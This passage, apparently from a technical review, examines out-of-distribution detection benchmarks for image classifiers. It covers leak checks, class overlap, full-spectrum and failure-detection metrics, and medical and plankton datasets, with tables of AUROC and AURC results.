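On the averaged figures, removing the linear classifier's condition would change none of the 52 decisions, because nearly every setting passes it. The evidence for including it comes from one class, a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware. That class was new, and the better distance scored only 0.574, but the linear classifier scored 0.910 and prevented a false alarm. Without more such cases, the check is hard to distinguish from a rule that treats any AUROC below 0.65 as suspicious.

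Balachandran then applied the check to 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets, half of which had already appeared among the 52 settings. The only alarm was the same false alarm for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. The audit couldn't have found a leak, since Balachandran fitted every detector on ID training data alone. It is reasonable evidence that false alarms are rare on these datasets, but it doesn't show how often published benchmarks contain leaks.

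More worryingly, the check flagged the original Tobacco leak in only two of the five training runs when applied to the network's ordinary features, where Balachandran recommends using it. It works decisively on the 77-number signatures, but there it also falsely flagged three of five CIFAR-10 classes that had been left out of the fit.

Comparing the scores with and without the suspect class in the fit is more reliable. Across the 20 matched pairs, the better distance scored between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class included and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. Even the cats went from 0.78 to 0.99 with the ResNet-50. But anyone who can remove a class from the fitting data could find it faster by searching the labels. The higher score isn't a valid benchmark result either, because the network has still learned the class, which would be new only if the network were retrained without it.

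### Overlap without a leak

A score below 0.5 can occur without a leak. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) found many such scores in tests where the OOD class was absent from the fitting data. They treated each of a dataset's ten classes as OOD in turn, as Ahmed and Courville did, but used no class labels in training. Their features were either raw pixels or codes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and rebuild images.

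Their overlap index is the share of an example's k nearest neighbours that belong to a different class, averaged over all examples. It is near 0 if the classes form separate clusters and near 1 if they are thoroughly mixed. The table compares it with the share of AUROCs below 0.5 across ten classes and three detectors. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Features | Overlap index | AUROCs below 0.5 |
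|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | VAE codes | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE codes | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette | VAE codes | 0.84 | 50% |

The averaging argument from the Tobacco case probably explains why the share approaches a half. When ten classes overlap heavily, leaving one out barely changes the fit, so the score is nearly the same every time and the ten AUROCs should average about 0.5. Ascárate and colleagues point out that reversing the score wouldn't help, because it would improve detection for some classes and worsen it for others, and nobody knows in advance which kind of new class will appear.

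Six rows from three datasets are limited evidence that the index predicts trouble. On Fashion-MNIST, the VAE codes have slightly less overlap than the pixels but far more scores below 0.5. The index seems useful as a rough warning about a dataset and its features, but it doesn't rule out Ahmed and Courville's design, because a trained classifier's features usually separate classes much better than pixels do.

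Balachandran ran a version of this index on the 52 settings. It separated leaks from clean settings with an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.995 for a score based on the leak check. The comparison isn't really fair, because the index is computed without the data used to fit the detector. It therefore gives the same value to each leak and its matched clean setting, which share the same network, features and class. Balachandran accepts that the two methods diagnose different faults.

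### Choosing the right repair

Neither of these methods would find the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues describe. One of the pairs in Balachandran's audit uses CIFAR-10 as ID data and STL-10 as OOD data, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. The leak check did not flag this pair, and the audit counts that as correct, which it is in the sense that no STL-10 images were in the fitting data. But a detector meant to find new classes should accept most of STL-10 as ID, and if the shared classes make up 90% of the images, an ideal detector would have an AUROC of only 55%. The detectors in the audit reached 77% and 80%, presumably because STL-10 images look different from CIFAR-10 images.

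When known objects appear in the OOD images, a tester can repair the benchmark by removing or relabelling those images and recalculating the scores, without changing the classifier or detector. A leaked class requires a new classifier and a refitted detector. Cleaning the test images wouldn't help, because every memo is correctly labelled as a memo. When classes overlap, there are no faulty images to delete, but the tester can look for features that separate the classes better or treat the result as a stress test for the features, as Ascárate and colleagues do.

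### Does cleaning make the test less realistic?

Hand cleaning also removes images that contain both known and unknown objects, which deployed systems often encounter. A photograph of an unfamiliar dish, for example, will probably show a plate, which is an ImageNet class. NINCO excludes such photographs, so it can't measure how a detector handles them. The remaining images may also be unusual, because removing six out of ten Places images favours scenes with few recognisable objects, such as a sky without an aeroplane.

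This does not justify keeping categorical contamination. A picture of a hayfield is still a picture of hay in deployment, so labelling it OOD is a mistake. Images like the flying fox near the oranges are harder because the right answer depends on the use. Someone searching a photo collection for oranges would want the label "orange", but someone running a wildlife survey would want the picture flagged. Leaving the image in the OOD set treats flagging as correct for every use and penalises the transformer for recognising the oranges. BROAD even counts photographs of two known classes as OOD.

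A benchmark could keep a clean set for comparing detectors and add a separate group of mixed images, with a stated rule for handling them. That group could start with the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues rejected as incidental contamination. To estimate errors in use, a tester would also need to label a random sample of the pictures the system actually receives to find out how common mixed images are.

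## Full-spectrum tests: known classes under new conditions

Suppose a classifier learned to recognise deer from the pictures of a few dozen wildlife cameras, and a new camera in another forest photographs a deer against a background unlike any in the training data. Researchers disagree about what an OOD detector should do with this picture. Some want the detector to accept it because "deer" is one of the classifier's classes. Others want the detector to flag it because the distribution has changed, and a third group would flag it only if the classifier mislabels the deer.

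### Accept it, flag it, or check the label

Zhang and colleagues favour accepting the picture. They point out that a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call an oddly lit dog something new. Their more practical reason is that systems often withhold the label of a flagged image. If a classifier can recognise deer in the new forest, a detector that flags them all causes correct labels to be withheld. The matching test is full-spectrum detection, which they credit to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The tester adds covariate-shifted images of known classes to the ID side and leaves the OOD side unchanged.

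The strongest reason to flag the picture is that a classifier's measured accuracy applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. An operator who learns that the pictures have changed can check some labels, clean the lens or retrain the classifier. The right response depends on the change, so *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats each corruption or dataset as its own family of OOD inputs.

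To test for this, researchers count known classes under new conditions as OOD. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does this with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, a set of ImageNet classes in other styles, such as drawings. Zhang and colleagues use the same two datasets as ID data, so flagging a drawing of a dog is correct in the first test but a mistake in theirs. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), a study of 40 detectors on medical and industrial images, also counts real covariate shifts as OOD.

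Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that if a detector is meant to prevent a classifier's silent mistakes, its evaluation should check whether the classifier's answers are correct. They note that many papers on OOD detection begin with the need to catch these mistakes but then test whether a detector can tell two datasets apart. Anyone who knows the correct label can also check whether a classifier got an unusual picture of a deer wrong, whereas it's a matter of opinion whether the picture is an outlier.

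The table shows what an ideal detector would do under each rule.

| Input | Accept known classes | Flag any shift | Flag mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, familiar conditions, correct label | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Known class, familiar conditions, wrong label | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Known class, new conditions, correct label | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Known class, new conditions, wrong label | Accept | Flag | Flag |
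| New class | Flag | Flag | Flag |

### OpenOOD scores with known classes added

The full-spectrum version of the ImageNet-1K benchmark in OpenOOD v1.5 has the same OOD sets as the standard version. Zhang and colleagues added 50,000 images of known classes to the 45,000 ordinary ID images. Of these additions, 10,000 are corrupted photographs spread evenly over 15 types of corruption and five severities, 10,000 are photographs from ImageNet-V2, and 30,000 are images from ImageNet-R, which covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes.

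Most detectors lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet-50. MOS, which had the smallest drop, trains the classifier with a two-level hierarchy of classes.

| Detector | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Near, added images only (calculated) | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.02 | 60.79 | 47.1 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
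| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 53.5 | 90.25 | 83.49 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 49.9 | 90.92 | 83.04 |
| MOS | 72.85 | 66.17 | 60.2 | 82.75 | – |

The calculated column follows from the other two near-OOD columns. AUROC is an average over ID images, so the full-spectrum score is a weighted average of the scores for the 45,000 ordinary images and the 50,000 added ones. For maximum softmax probability, the added images must score about 47%. This is below the 50% expected by chance, so the method ranks known classes under new conditions as slightly more suspicious than classes the network never learned.

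That may not be a failure. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.18% on the ordinary images to 54.35% on the full set, so by the same arithmetic it labelled only about 35% of the added images correctly. A detector with a perfect score on the full-spectrum test would accept all of the added images, including the two in three that the classifier mislabelled. I think this is the most serious objection to using the test as a measure of safety. Zhang and colleagues' argument is much stronger for a classifier that stays accurate under the new conditions.

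The size of the drop also depends on how many covariate-shifted images the tester adds. They make up more than half of the ID images in the full-spectrum test, and nobody has shown that this resembles the share in any particular application. If they made up only a tenth, maximum softmax probability would score about 73.1% on near-OOD instead of 60.79%.

Training on altered images helped in some cases. AugMix raised SHE's near-OOD score in the full-spectrum test from 61.21% to 69.66%, the highest Zhang and colleagues found. It raised the near-OOD score of maximum softmax probability by only 2.35 points and barely changed SHE's far-OOD score. DeepAugment, another such method, lowered GradNorm's far-OOD score from 83.49% to 76.27%, and Zhang and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

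### ImageNet-X: the same styles on both sides

Zhang and colleagues added drawings and corrupted photographs only to the ID side, so a detector that accepted every drawing, whatever it showed, would not be penalized. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) object that such a design makes it hard to separate the effects of content and style. They built three benchmarks in which the ID and OOD images come from the same sources and differ only in class.

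ImageNet-X splits the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K into an ID half and an OOD half, each with 25,000 images. Noda and colleagues grouped the classes by their immediate parent in WordNet and divided each group between the two halves. For example, Dalmatians are ID and Great Pyrenees are OOD. Some classes have no such sibling in the other half, because with 558 groups for 1,000 classes, at least 116 groups must contain a single class. Splitting by label also keeps any photograph that shows both a known and an unknown class.

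ImageNet-FS-X applies the same split to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, so drawings and corrupted photographs appear on both sides. Together with the original photographs, each side has about 50,000 images. (The published table lists 987 classes for ImageNet-R, which has only 200, so some of its class counts must be wrong.)

Wilds-FS-X uses two datasets from WILDS, a collection of shifts that occur in real applications. iWildCam has pictures from wildlife cameras, and the new conditions are new camera locations. Noda and colleagues randomly chose 91 animal classes as ID and used the other 90, plus "empty" (pictures without an animal), as OOD. FMoW has satellite images of 62 types of building or land use, which they split into 31 ID and 31 OOD classes. Its new conditions are later or earlier years.

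They tested nine detectors that use CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class, such as the class name. MCM, the simplest detector, is equivalent to maximum softmax probability. NegLabel, EOE and CLIPN-A also use texts or labels meant to represent things outside the known classes. These four methods and GL-MCM are "zero-shot", meaning they need no training on ID images. The last four in the table are "few-shot" and learn their texts from up to 16 images per class. "Common" combines iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and "hard" combines SSB-hard and NINCO. All scores are AUROC in percent.

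| Detector | Common | Hard | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.52 | 63.72 | 74.32 | 68.83 | 52.80 | 76.42 |
| GL-MCM | 92.08 | 67.43 | 75.36 | 70.79 | 52.85 | 72.46 |
| NegLabel | 94.83 | 70.44 | 72.15 | 68.50 | 53.73 | 78.74 |
| EOE | 93.11 | 67.85 | 77.07 | 71.76 | 55.45 | 62.71 |
| CLIPN-A | 93.76 | 82.51 | 77.08 | 69.81 | 55.89 | 61.60 |
| CoOp | 92.38 | 67.54 | 76.63 | 69.41 | 56.44 | 71.35 |
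| LoCoOp | 93.49 | 67.77 | 73.74 | 68.40 | 55.99 | 65.50 |
| NegPrompt | 92.73 | 76.91 | 80.95 | 75.14 | 56.33 | 57.62 |
| IDPrompt | 90.35 | 60.43 | 67.42 | 62.28 | 51.37 | 60.18 |

On the common sets, the nine detectors score within five points of each other. On ImageNet-X, their scores span more than 13 points and their order changes, with NegLabel falling from first to eighth. Contamination may explain some of the differences between ImageNet-X and the hard sets. SSB-hard supplies 89% of the hard OOD images, and an ideal detector would score about 81% on the combined set at the contamination rate that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in SSB-hard. CLIPN-A scored 82.51%, so it may have gained by flagging known objects as OOD.

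Adding the new styles in ImageNet-FS-X lowered every score, by 3.7 to 7.3 points. Noda and colleagues report that few-shot detectors lost more than zero-shot ones and suggest that training on a few images makes a detector depend on the style of those images. The evidence for this is thin, because the average losses were close (5.9 points for few-shot detectors and 5.3 for zero-shot ones) and the detector that lost the most, CLIPN-A, is zero-shot.

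The order of the detectors hardly changed between ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). Noda and colleagues conclude that adding covariate shift doesn't substantially change the ranking if the semantic shift stays the same. That may be true here, but the two benchmarks also share their classes and many of their images. About a quarter of the ID–OOD pairs that determine AUROC in ImageNet-FS-X come from ImageNet-X.

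The ImageNet ranking of detectors doesn't carry over to iWildCam. NegPrompt is best on both ImageNet benchmarks but worst on iWildCam, where NegLabel is best. The rank correlation between ImageNet-FS-X and iWildCam, calculated from the scores in the table, is −0.27. With nine detectors, this is weak evidence that the order reverses, but it gives no reason to expect the best detector on ImageNet to be best on wildlife pictures. On FMoW, every detector performs close to chance.

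### Low accuracy on wildlife and satellite pictures

Classification was hard on these two datasets too. The table gives the percentage of ID images that each method labelled correctly.

| Method | FMoW, familiar years | FMoW, new years | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 20.14 | 22.56 | 7.63 | 14.68 |
| CoOp | 37.97 | 39.53 | 40.79 | 41.44 |
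| LoCoOp | 38.57 | 40.25 | 45.43 | 43.10 |
| NegPrompt | 35.62 | 37.89 | 36.24 | 37.45 |
| IDPrompt | 24.94 | 27.64 | 9.27 | 12.38 |

In nine of the ten comparisons, accuracy is higher under the new conditions. The likely reason is that CLIP's performance depends mostly on its original training on pictures and captions. A zero-shot method uses none of the WILDS training pictures, so it has no advantage on the "familiar" cameras. The proportions of species also differ between the two sets. The low scores therefore show that CLIP performs poorly on wildlife and satellite pictures, but they are weak evidence about covariate shift. A classifier trained on the familiar cameras would make a better test. Publishing AUROC separately for familiar and new conditions would also help, since the benchmark combines them.

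Under the benchmark's rules, a detector should flag pictures in the "empty" class, which contain no animal, just as it should flag pictures of unknown species. A biologist might want to discard the empty pictures and look closely at the unknown species, so a single OOD score for both isn't obviously useful.

Noda and colleagues stress that better classification didn't lead to better detection. On iWildCam, LoCoOp classifies almost half of the ID images correctly and has an AUROC of 65.50%, while MCM, which uses zero-shot CLIP, classifies at most 15% correctly but reaches 76.42%. MCM is the better detector under the full-spectrum rule, though it would probably assign the wrong species to most of the images it accepted.

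### FD-Shifts: counting the classifier's mistakes

FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, would penalise MCM for those labels. It tests whether a method assigns higher confidence to a classifier's correct answers than to its wrong ones. The test images include ordinary images, corrupted images, new classes, and what Jaeger and colleagues call sub-class shifts, which are known classes in unfamiliar forms, such as an animal at a new camera location or an unseen breed of a known animal.

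The metric uses two quantities, which both depend on the threshold:

- **Coverage** is the share of all inputs that the system accepts.
- **Risk** is the share of accepted inputs that the classifier got wrong.

A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold moves. AURC is the area under this curve, or roughly the average risk over all thresholds, so lower is better. For example, suppose a classifier labels five pictures and gets the third and fifth most confident answers wrong. As the system accepts the pictures one by one, from most to least confident, the risk is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which averages 0.197.

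AUROC, computed with mistakes in place of OOD inputs, can fall even when a classifier makes fewer mistakes. In this example it would be 0.833, because the correct answer is the more confident one in five of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. If a better classifier got only the third of the same five pictures wrong, AUROC would drop to 0.5, while AURC would improve to 0.157.

This matters because many methods retrain the classifier, and retraining that added easily caught mistakes could raise a method's AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues found a case in which the two metrics disagree. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability that the classifier is right. On ordinary CIFAR images, it separated mistakes from correct answers better than a softmax baseline using dropout, which averages 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. But the baseline's classifier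 was more accurate, and the baseline had the better AURC on CIFAR-100, at 67.0 compared with 72.7 for ConfidNet (multiplied by 1,000, as in all their results).

AURC also has drawbacks. It depends on the share of failures in the test, r. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is 0.153 when half of the inputs are failures and 0.403 when three-quarters are. AURC also counts a mistake much more heavily if the classifier was confident. In a test with five pictures, a mistake on the most confident one adds 0.457 to the average risk, and a mistake on the least confident one adds 0.04. This weighting might suit a hospital, but a user with a fixed threshold may prefer the risk at that threshold. Jaeger and colleagues accept that some uses call for a single point on the curve.

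Every image from a new class counts as a failure, since the classifier can't name it correctly. ID images that the classifier got wrong are left out so that the result depends on the new classes.

### Softmax against the newer methods

No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests. The table gives some results for a vision transformer, as AURC × 1,000. Since AURC depends on the share of failures, only numbers in the same row are comparable.

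| Test | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new camera locations | 70.6 | 88.4 | 170 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| iWildCam, held-out classes | 267 | 271 | 360 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 as new classes | 192 | 192 | 185 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet as new classes | 208 | 205 | 185 |

Methods designed for OOD detection did best mainly when the new classes came from a different dataset. The Mahalanobis distance does better than maximum softmax probability in the last two rows and clearly worse in the first four. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that methods designed for OOD detection are relevant only to a narrow range of shifts.

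The result for softmax is less surprising given that a softmax probability is the classifier's own estimate that its label is right, and most of the tests score methods on how well they predict this. "Best overall" also depends on the mix of tests, and a benchmark made up only of new classes would favour other methods. The study had no results for energy or the nearest-neighbour distance, two of the stronger detectors in OpenOOD.

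Earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax because of rounding. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with 32 bits, and when a classifier is very confident, many of them round to exactly 1, so those images can no longer be ranked. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found such rounding in 82% of cases. Switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for catching mistakes from 85.85% to 94.90%. The convolutional network gained almost nothing on the same images. Anyone who uses maximum softmax probability as a baseline for a transformer should check for this rounding first.

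### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Softmax's success at catching mistakes doesn't make it a good test of whether an input is OOD. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither of the two common kinds of detector measures the probability that an input comes from another distribution. Scores such as the Mahalanobis distance measure whether an input's features are unusual, while scores such as maximum softmax probability and energy measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose.

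Features can fail because training a classifier doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a new class, much as Long and colleagues argued using dog breeds. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as OOD data. The network had 95% accuracy on the known classes, but the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

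Even when the features contain the necessary information, the detector has to find it among many irrelevant directions. Li and colleagues tested four ImageNet classifiers, using the OOD images themselves to choose which directions to keep. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so nobody could choose them in advance for unknown data.

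A classifier's uncertainty about the label is an unreliable sign that an image is out-of-distribution (OOD). Classifiers have low confidence on ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several known objects, though these are in-distribution (ID). When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as ID data, AUROC against new classes was only about 60%. A classifier can also assign a wrong label with high confidence. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, maximum softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images across 14 networks and three OOD sets.

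One of Li and colleagues' main examples is weaker than it looks. They found that scores based on the logits did no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found a zebra in one of these images, and "zebra" is an ImageNet class, so a classifier that confidently names it is right. Li and colleagues also call part of the error "irreducible", but they measure this part with a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features. A more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

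Modelling the training data directly doesn't remove the problem, because a better model of the ID data can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues show this with an example in which ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the ID data gives a high OOD score to any value far from 0, on either side, and its AUROC is 85.5%. Using the value itself as the score gives 92.1%, because the OOD values tend to be higher. The ideal score is again the likelihood ratio, which requires knowing something about the OOD data.

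They conclude that researchers have to choose between generalising to shifted data and detecting it. When images come from a different hospital, or digits are typed instead of handwritten, they expect many users to prefer a classifier that keeps working. They add that convolutional networks are built to ignore changes such as an object's position, so using their outputs to detect covariate shift works against that design.

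### The cost of training on outliers

The two goals can conflict under Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about outliers. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without this method, using OpenOOD's 597 ImageNet classes as the outliers. Outlier Exposure improved detection of new classes on most of six OOD sets, but not on MNIST, whose digits look nothing like the outliers.

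They then measured classification accuracy on known classes under covariate shift, using CIFAR-10-C and two other photograph collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Outlier Exposure improved OOD detection but lowered accuracy by more than 10% across these sets, a loss that testing detection alone would have missed.

Li and colleagues also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. With the same kind of network and the same outliers, however, Zhang and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure raised near-OOD AUROC from 88.03% to 94.82% and lowered accuracy only from 95.06% to 94.63%. They didn't measure this method's accuracy under covariate shift, so their results don't contradict the loss there. The choice of outliers may account for some of that loss. STL-10 and CINIC-10 both contain pictures from ImageNet, as do the outliers, so the network may have learned to assign low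 confidence to anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet photograph. Repeating the experiment with outliers from another source would test this.

Adding "something else" as an extra class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

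Balachandran responds to the paper in a discussion of the Tobacco leak and calls the two findings complementary. Li and colleagues describe a limit of the detectors on clean benchmarks, whereas the Tobacco failure came from a fault in the benchmark that retraining could remove. The repaired test also counts against the strongest version of Li and colleagues' claim, because a plain Mahalanobis distance detected memos well there, even though it measured only how unusual the memos' features were.

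## Medical scans, plankton and satellite images: shifts taken from practice

A pathology laboratory that trains a classifier on slides from one scanner and then buys another has much the same problem as the wildlife survey with a new camera. Such changes leave records, so a tester can collect real images from before and after instead of simulating the difference. Simulated changes can be too mild. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports that in mammography, classical stress tests suggested a new scanner would barely affect a classifier's performance, but performance fell substantially on real images from other scanners.

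OpenMIBOOD, by Gutbrod and colleagues, builds three medical imaging benchmarks from 14 datasets. The MIDOG classifier detects dividing cells in tumour slides. The PhaKIR classifier identifies the instruments used in gallbladder operations, and the OASIS-3 classifier distinguishes brain scans of healthy people from those of Alzheimer's patients.

| Group | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
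| ID | Human breast tumours, one scanner | Smoke-free footage, one hospital | T1-weighted MRI |
| Covariate-shifted ID | Two other scanners | Medium or heavy smoke | T2-weighted MRI; one withheld scanner |
| Near-OOD | Six other tumour types | Other instruments and operations | Strokes; brain tumours; CT |
| Far-OOD | Cells with other stains | Bowel polyps; eye surgery | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

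Near-OOD data usually show something new from the same field, and far-OOD data come from a different medical application or part of the body. Gutbrod and colleagues also count data as near-OOD when the labels still apply but the recording has changed so much that they expect the classifier to be unreliable. For example, the CT scans in OASIS-3 are near-OOD because brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT than on MRI, even though both kinds of scan show the same people. T2-weighted MRI, a different setting of the same technique, remains covariate-shifted ID.

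They compare each group with the ID data separately and want the detector to flag all three, whereas a full-spectrum test would count flagging the covariate-shifted images as an error. They reason that hospitals often have too little training data for a classifier to handle images from new equipment, so a warning may be more useful.

### Ten domains of tumour slides

The MIDOG images come from 503 tumour cases that Aubreville, Wilm and colleagues (2023) describe in *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection*. Pathologists count dividing cells to judge how aggressive a tumour is, and the dataset marks these cells and others that resemble them. Gutbrod and colleagues cut out 50-by-50-pixel squares and trained a ResNet-50 to sort them into dividing cells, lookalikes and neither.

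The table shows what changes in each of the ten domains, with AUROC in percent for three detectors.

| Domain | Tumour | Laboratory | Scanner | Group | Mahalanobis, several layers | ViM | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Breast, human | Utrecht | Hamamatsu XR | ID | – | – | – |
| 1b | Breast, human | Utrecht | Hamamatsu S360 | Shifted ID | 98.56 | 58.97 | 51.71 |
| 1c | Breast, human | Utrecht | ScanScope CS2 | Shifted ID | 99.82 | 60.48 | 55.02 |
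| 2 | Lung, dog | Vienna | Pannoramic Scan II | Near | 99.56 | 69.06 | 56.70 |
| 3 | Lymphosarcoma, dog | Vienna | Pannoramic Scan II | Near | 99.71 | 68.22 | 58.86 |
| 4 | Mast cell, dog | Berlin | ScanScope CS2 | Near | 99.68 | 65.87 | 56.01 |
| 5 | Neuroendocrine, human | Utrecht | Hamamatsu XR | Near | 71.50 | 61.97 | 60.16 |
| 6a | Soft tissue, dog | New York | Pannoramic Scan II | Near | 98.95 | 61.78 | 54.09 |
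| 6b | Soft tissue, dog | Vienna | Pannoramic Scan II | Near | 99.71 | 61.13 | 51.80 |
| 7 | Melanoma, human | Utrecht | Hamamatsu XR | Near | 73.78 | 50.65 | 53.71 |

In MIDOG, domains 1b and 1c change the scanner but keep the tumour type, species and laboratory. Domains 5 and 7 change only the tumour type, and the other five change all four. The results for each domain show that the multi-layer Mahalanobis distance is almost perfect whenever the scanner changes and much weaker when it doesn't. From the method's near-OOD average of 91.84% alone, a reader might conclude that it recognises unfamiliar tumours, when it is probably recognising mostly the scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing domains 5 and 6a, and point out that early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours.

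The weakness in domain 5 would be serious in use. To catch 95% of the neuroendocrine crops, this detector would have to flag 84% of the ordinary breast-tumour crops. (Despite the ID-based threshold that the paper describes, the FPR95 values in the MIDOG table of Gutbrod and colleagues all correspond to whole numbers of the 251 ID test crops, so they seem to be false-alarm rates at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs.)

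It's also debatable whether the near-OOD crops should be flagged. The classifier's labels don't include tumour type, and a dividing cell in a melanoma is still a dividing cell. Gutbrod and colleagues treat the new tissue as a semantic shift, but by the label criterion it would be a covariate shift. If only crops that the classifier mislabels should be flagged, the answer depends on the classifier's accuracy in each domain.

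### Which detectors lead

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc detectors. The table gives near-OOD AUROC in percent for seven of them. The last column has the corresponding OpenOOD v1.5 results on ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Medical average | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.84 | 97.11 | 99.46 | 96.14 | – |
| ViM | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 | 80.74 | 72.08 |
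| Mahalanobis, last layer | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 | 78.61 | 55.44 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 61.63 | 55.44 | 97.66 | 71.58 | 71.10 |
| ASH | 56.02 | 40.17 | 76.52 | 57.57 | 78.17 |
| Maximum softmax | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 | 76.02 |
| Energy | 56.85 | 40.18 | 49.39 | 48.81 | 75.89 |

The order is nearly reversed. ASH is the best of these on ImageNet-1K but ranks 12th of 24 on the medical benchmarks, while the last-layer Mahalanobis distance goes from worst to fourth. ViM comes closest to doing well on both. (The next section looks at how far rankings transfer in general.)

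Detectors that use features generally did better on the medical images than those that use only the classifier's outputs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than everyday photographs and belong to fewer classes, so their features may form tighter clusters. Another possible reason, based on the MIDOG results, is that most of the near sets also look different. In domains 5 and 7, where only the tumour type changes, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance scores 63.67% and 52.45%, about the same as maximum softmax probability. The medical average also depends heavily on OASIS-3, where the Mahalanobis distance scores 43 points higher than softmax, compared with 7 on MIDOG.

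Some of the low scores for softmax may not reflect mistakes by the classifier. In PhaKIR's far group, the classifier was more confident in predicting "no instrument" for the polyp images than for in-distribution images. Gutbrod and colleagues give this as an example of poor discrimination, but only ten of the 1,000 polyp images contain an instrument, so "no instrument" is usually the right answer. A detector meant to notice the wrong kind of operation should still flag these images.

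### Plankton and bubbles

Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, started from a single collection, DYB-PlanktonNet, which contains images of plankton and particles from Daya Bay in China. Like Ahmed and Courville, they wanted the OOD images to come from the same source as the ID images, so they divided the collection's own 92 classes:

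- 54 ID classes of plankton that a monitoring service would want to recognise, including jellyfish that can block a power station's cooling water
- 26 near-OOD classes of related organisms that are rarer or less important to monitor
- 12 far-OOD classes, mostly bubbles, particles and fragments of bodies

The line between ID and near-OOD depends partly on what the monitoring service needs. The bubbles and particles are realistic far-OOD data because the camera records them. Han and colleagues added a second far-OOD group from seven standard datasets, including house numbers and everyday photographs, which an underwater camera is very unlikely to record.

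They tested 22 detectors. These are some of the AUROCs, in percent:

| Detector | Near | Bubbles and particles | Standard datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 96.26 | 97.57 | 99.97 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.40 | 96.67 | 99.98 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 94.85 | 95.17 | 98.13 |
| Maximum softmax | 94.41 | 93.54 | 87.58 |
| Energy | 94.73 | 87.53 | 94.05 |

ViM is best on the two groups from the bay. The standard datasets would be a poor substitute for the bubbles and particles. The Mahalanobis distance separates the standard datasets from ID images almost perfectly, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it also accepts 21% of the bubbles and particles.

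Sixteen of the 22 detectors score higher on the near group than on the bubbles and particles, but this doesn't show that related plankton are easier to detect, because a detector's near and far scores can come from different networks. Han and colleagues trained nine kinds of network and reported the best one for each detector, choosing separately for the near and far tests. Energy's near result, for example, comes from a DenseNet and its two far results from a vision transformer. Han and colleagues also used OOD test results to choose the networks, so all the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

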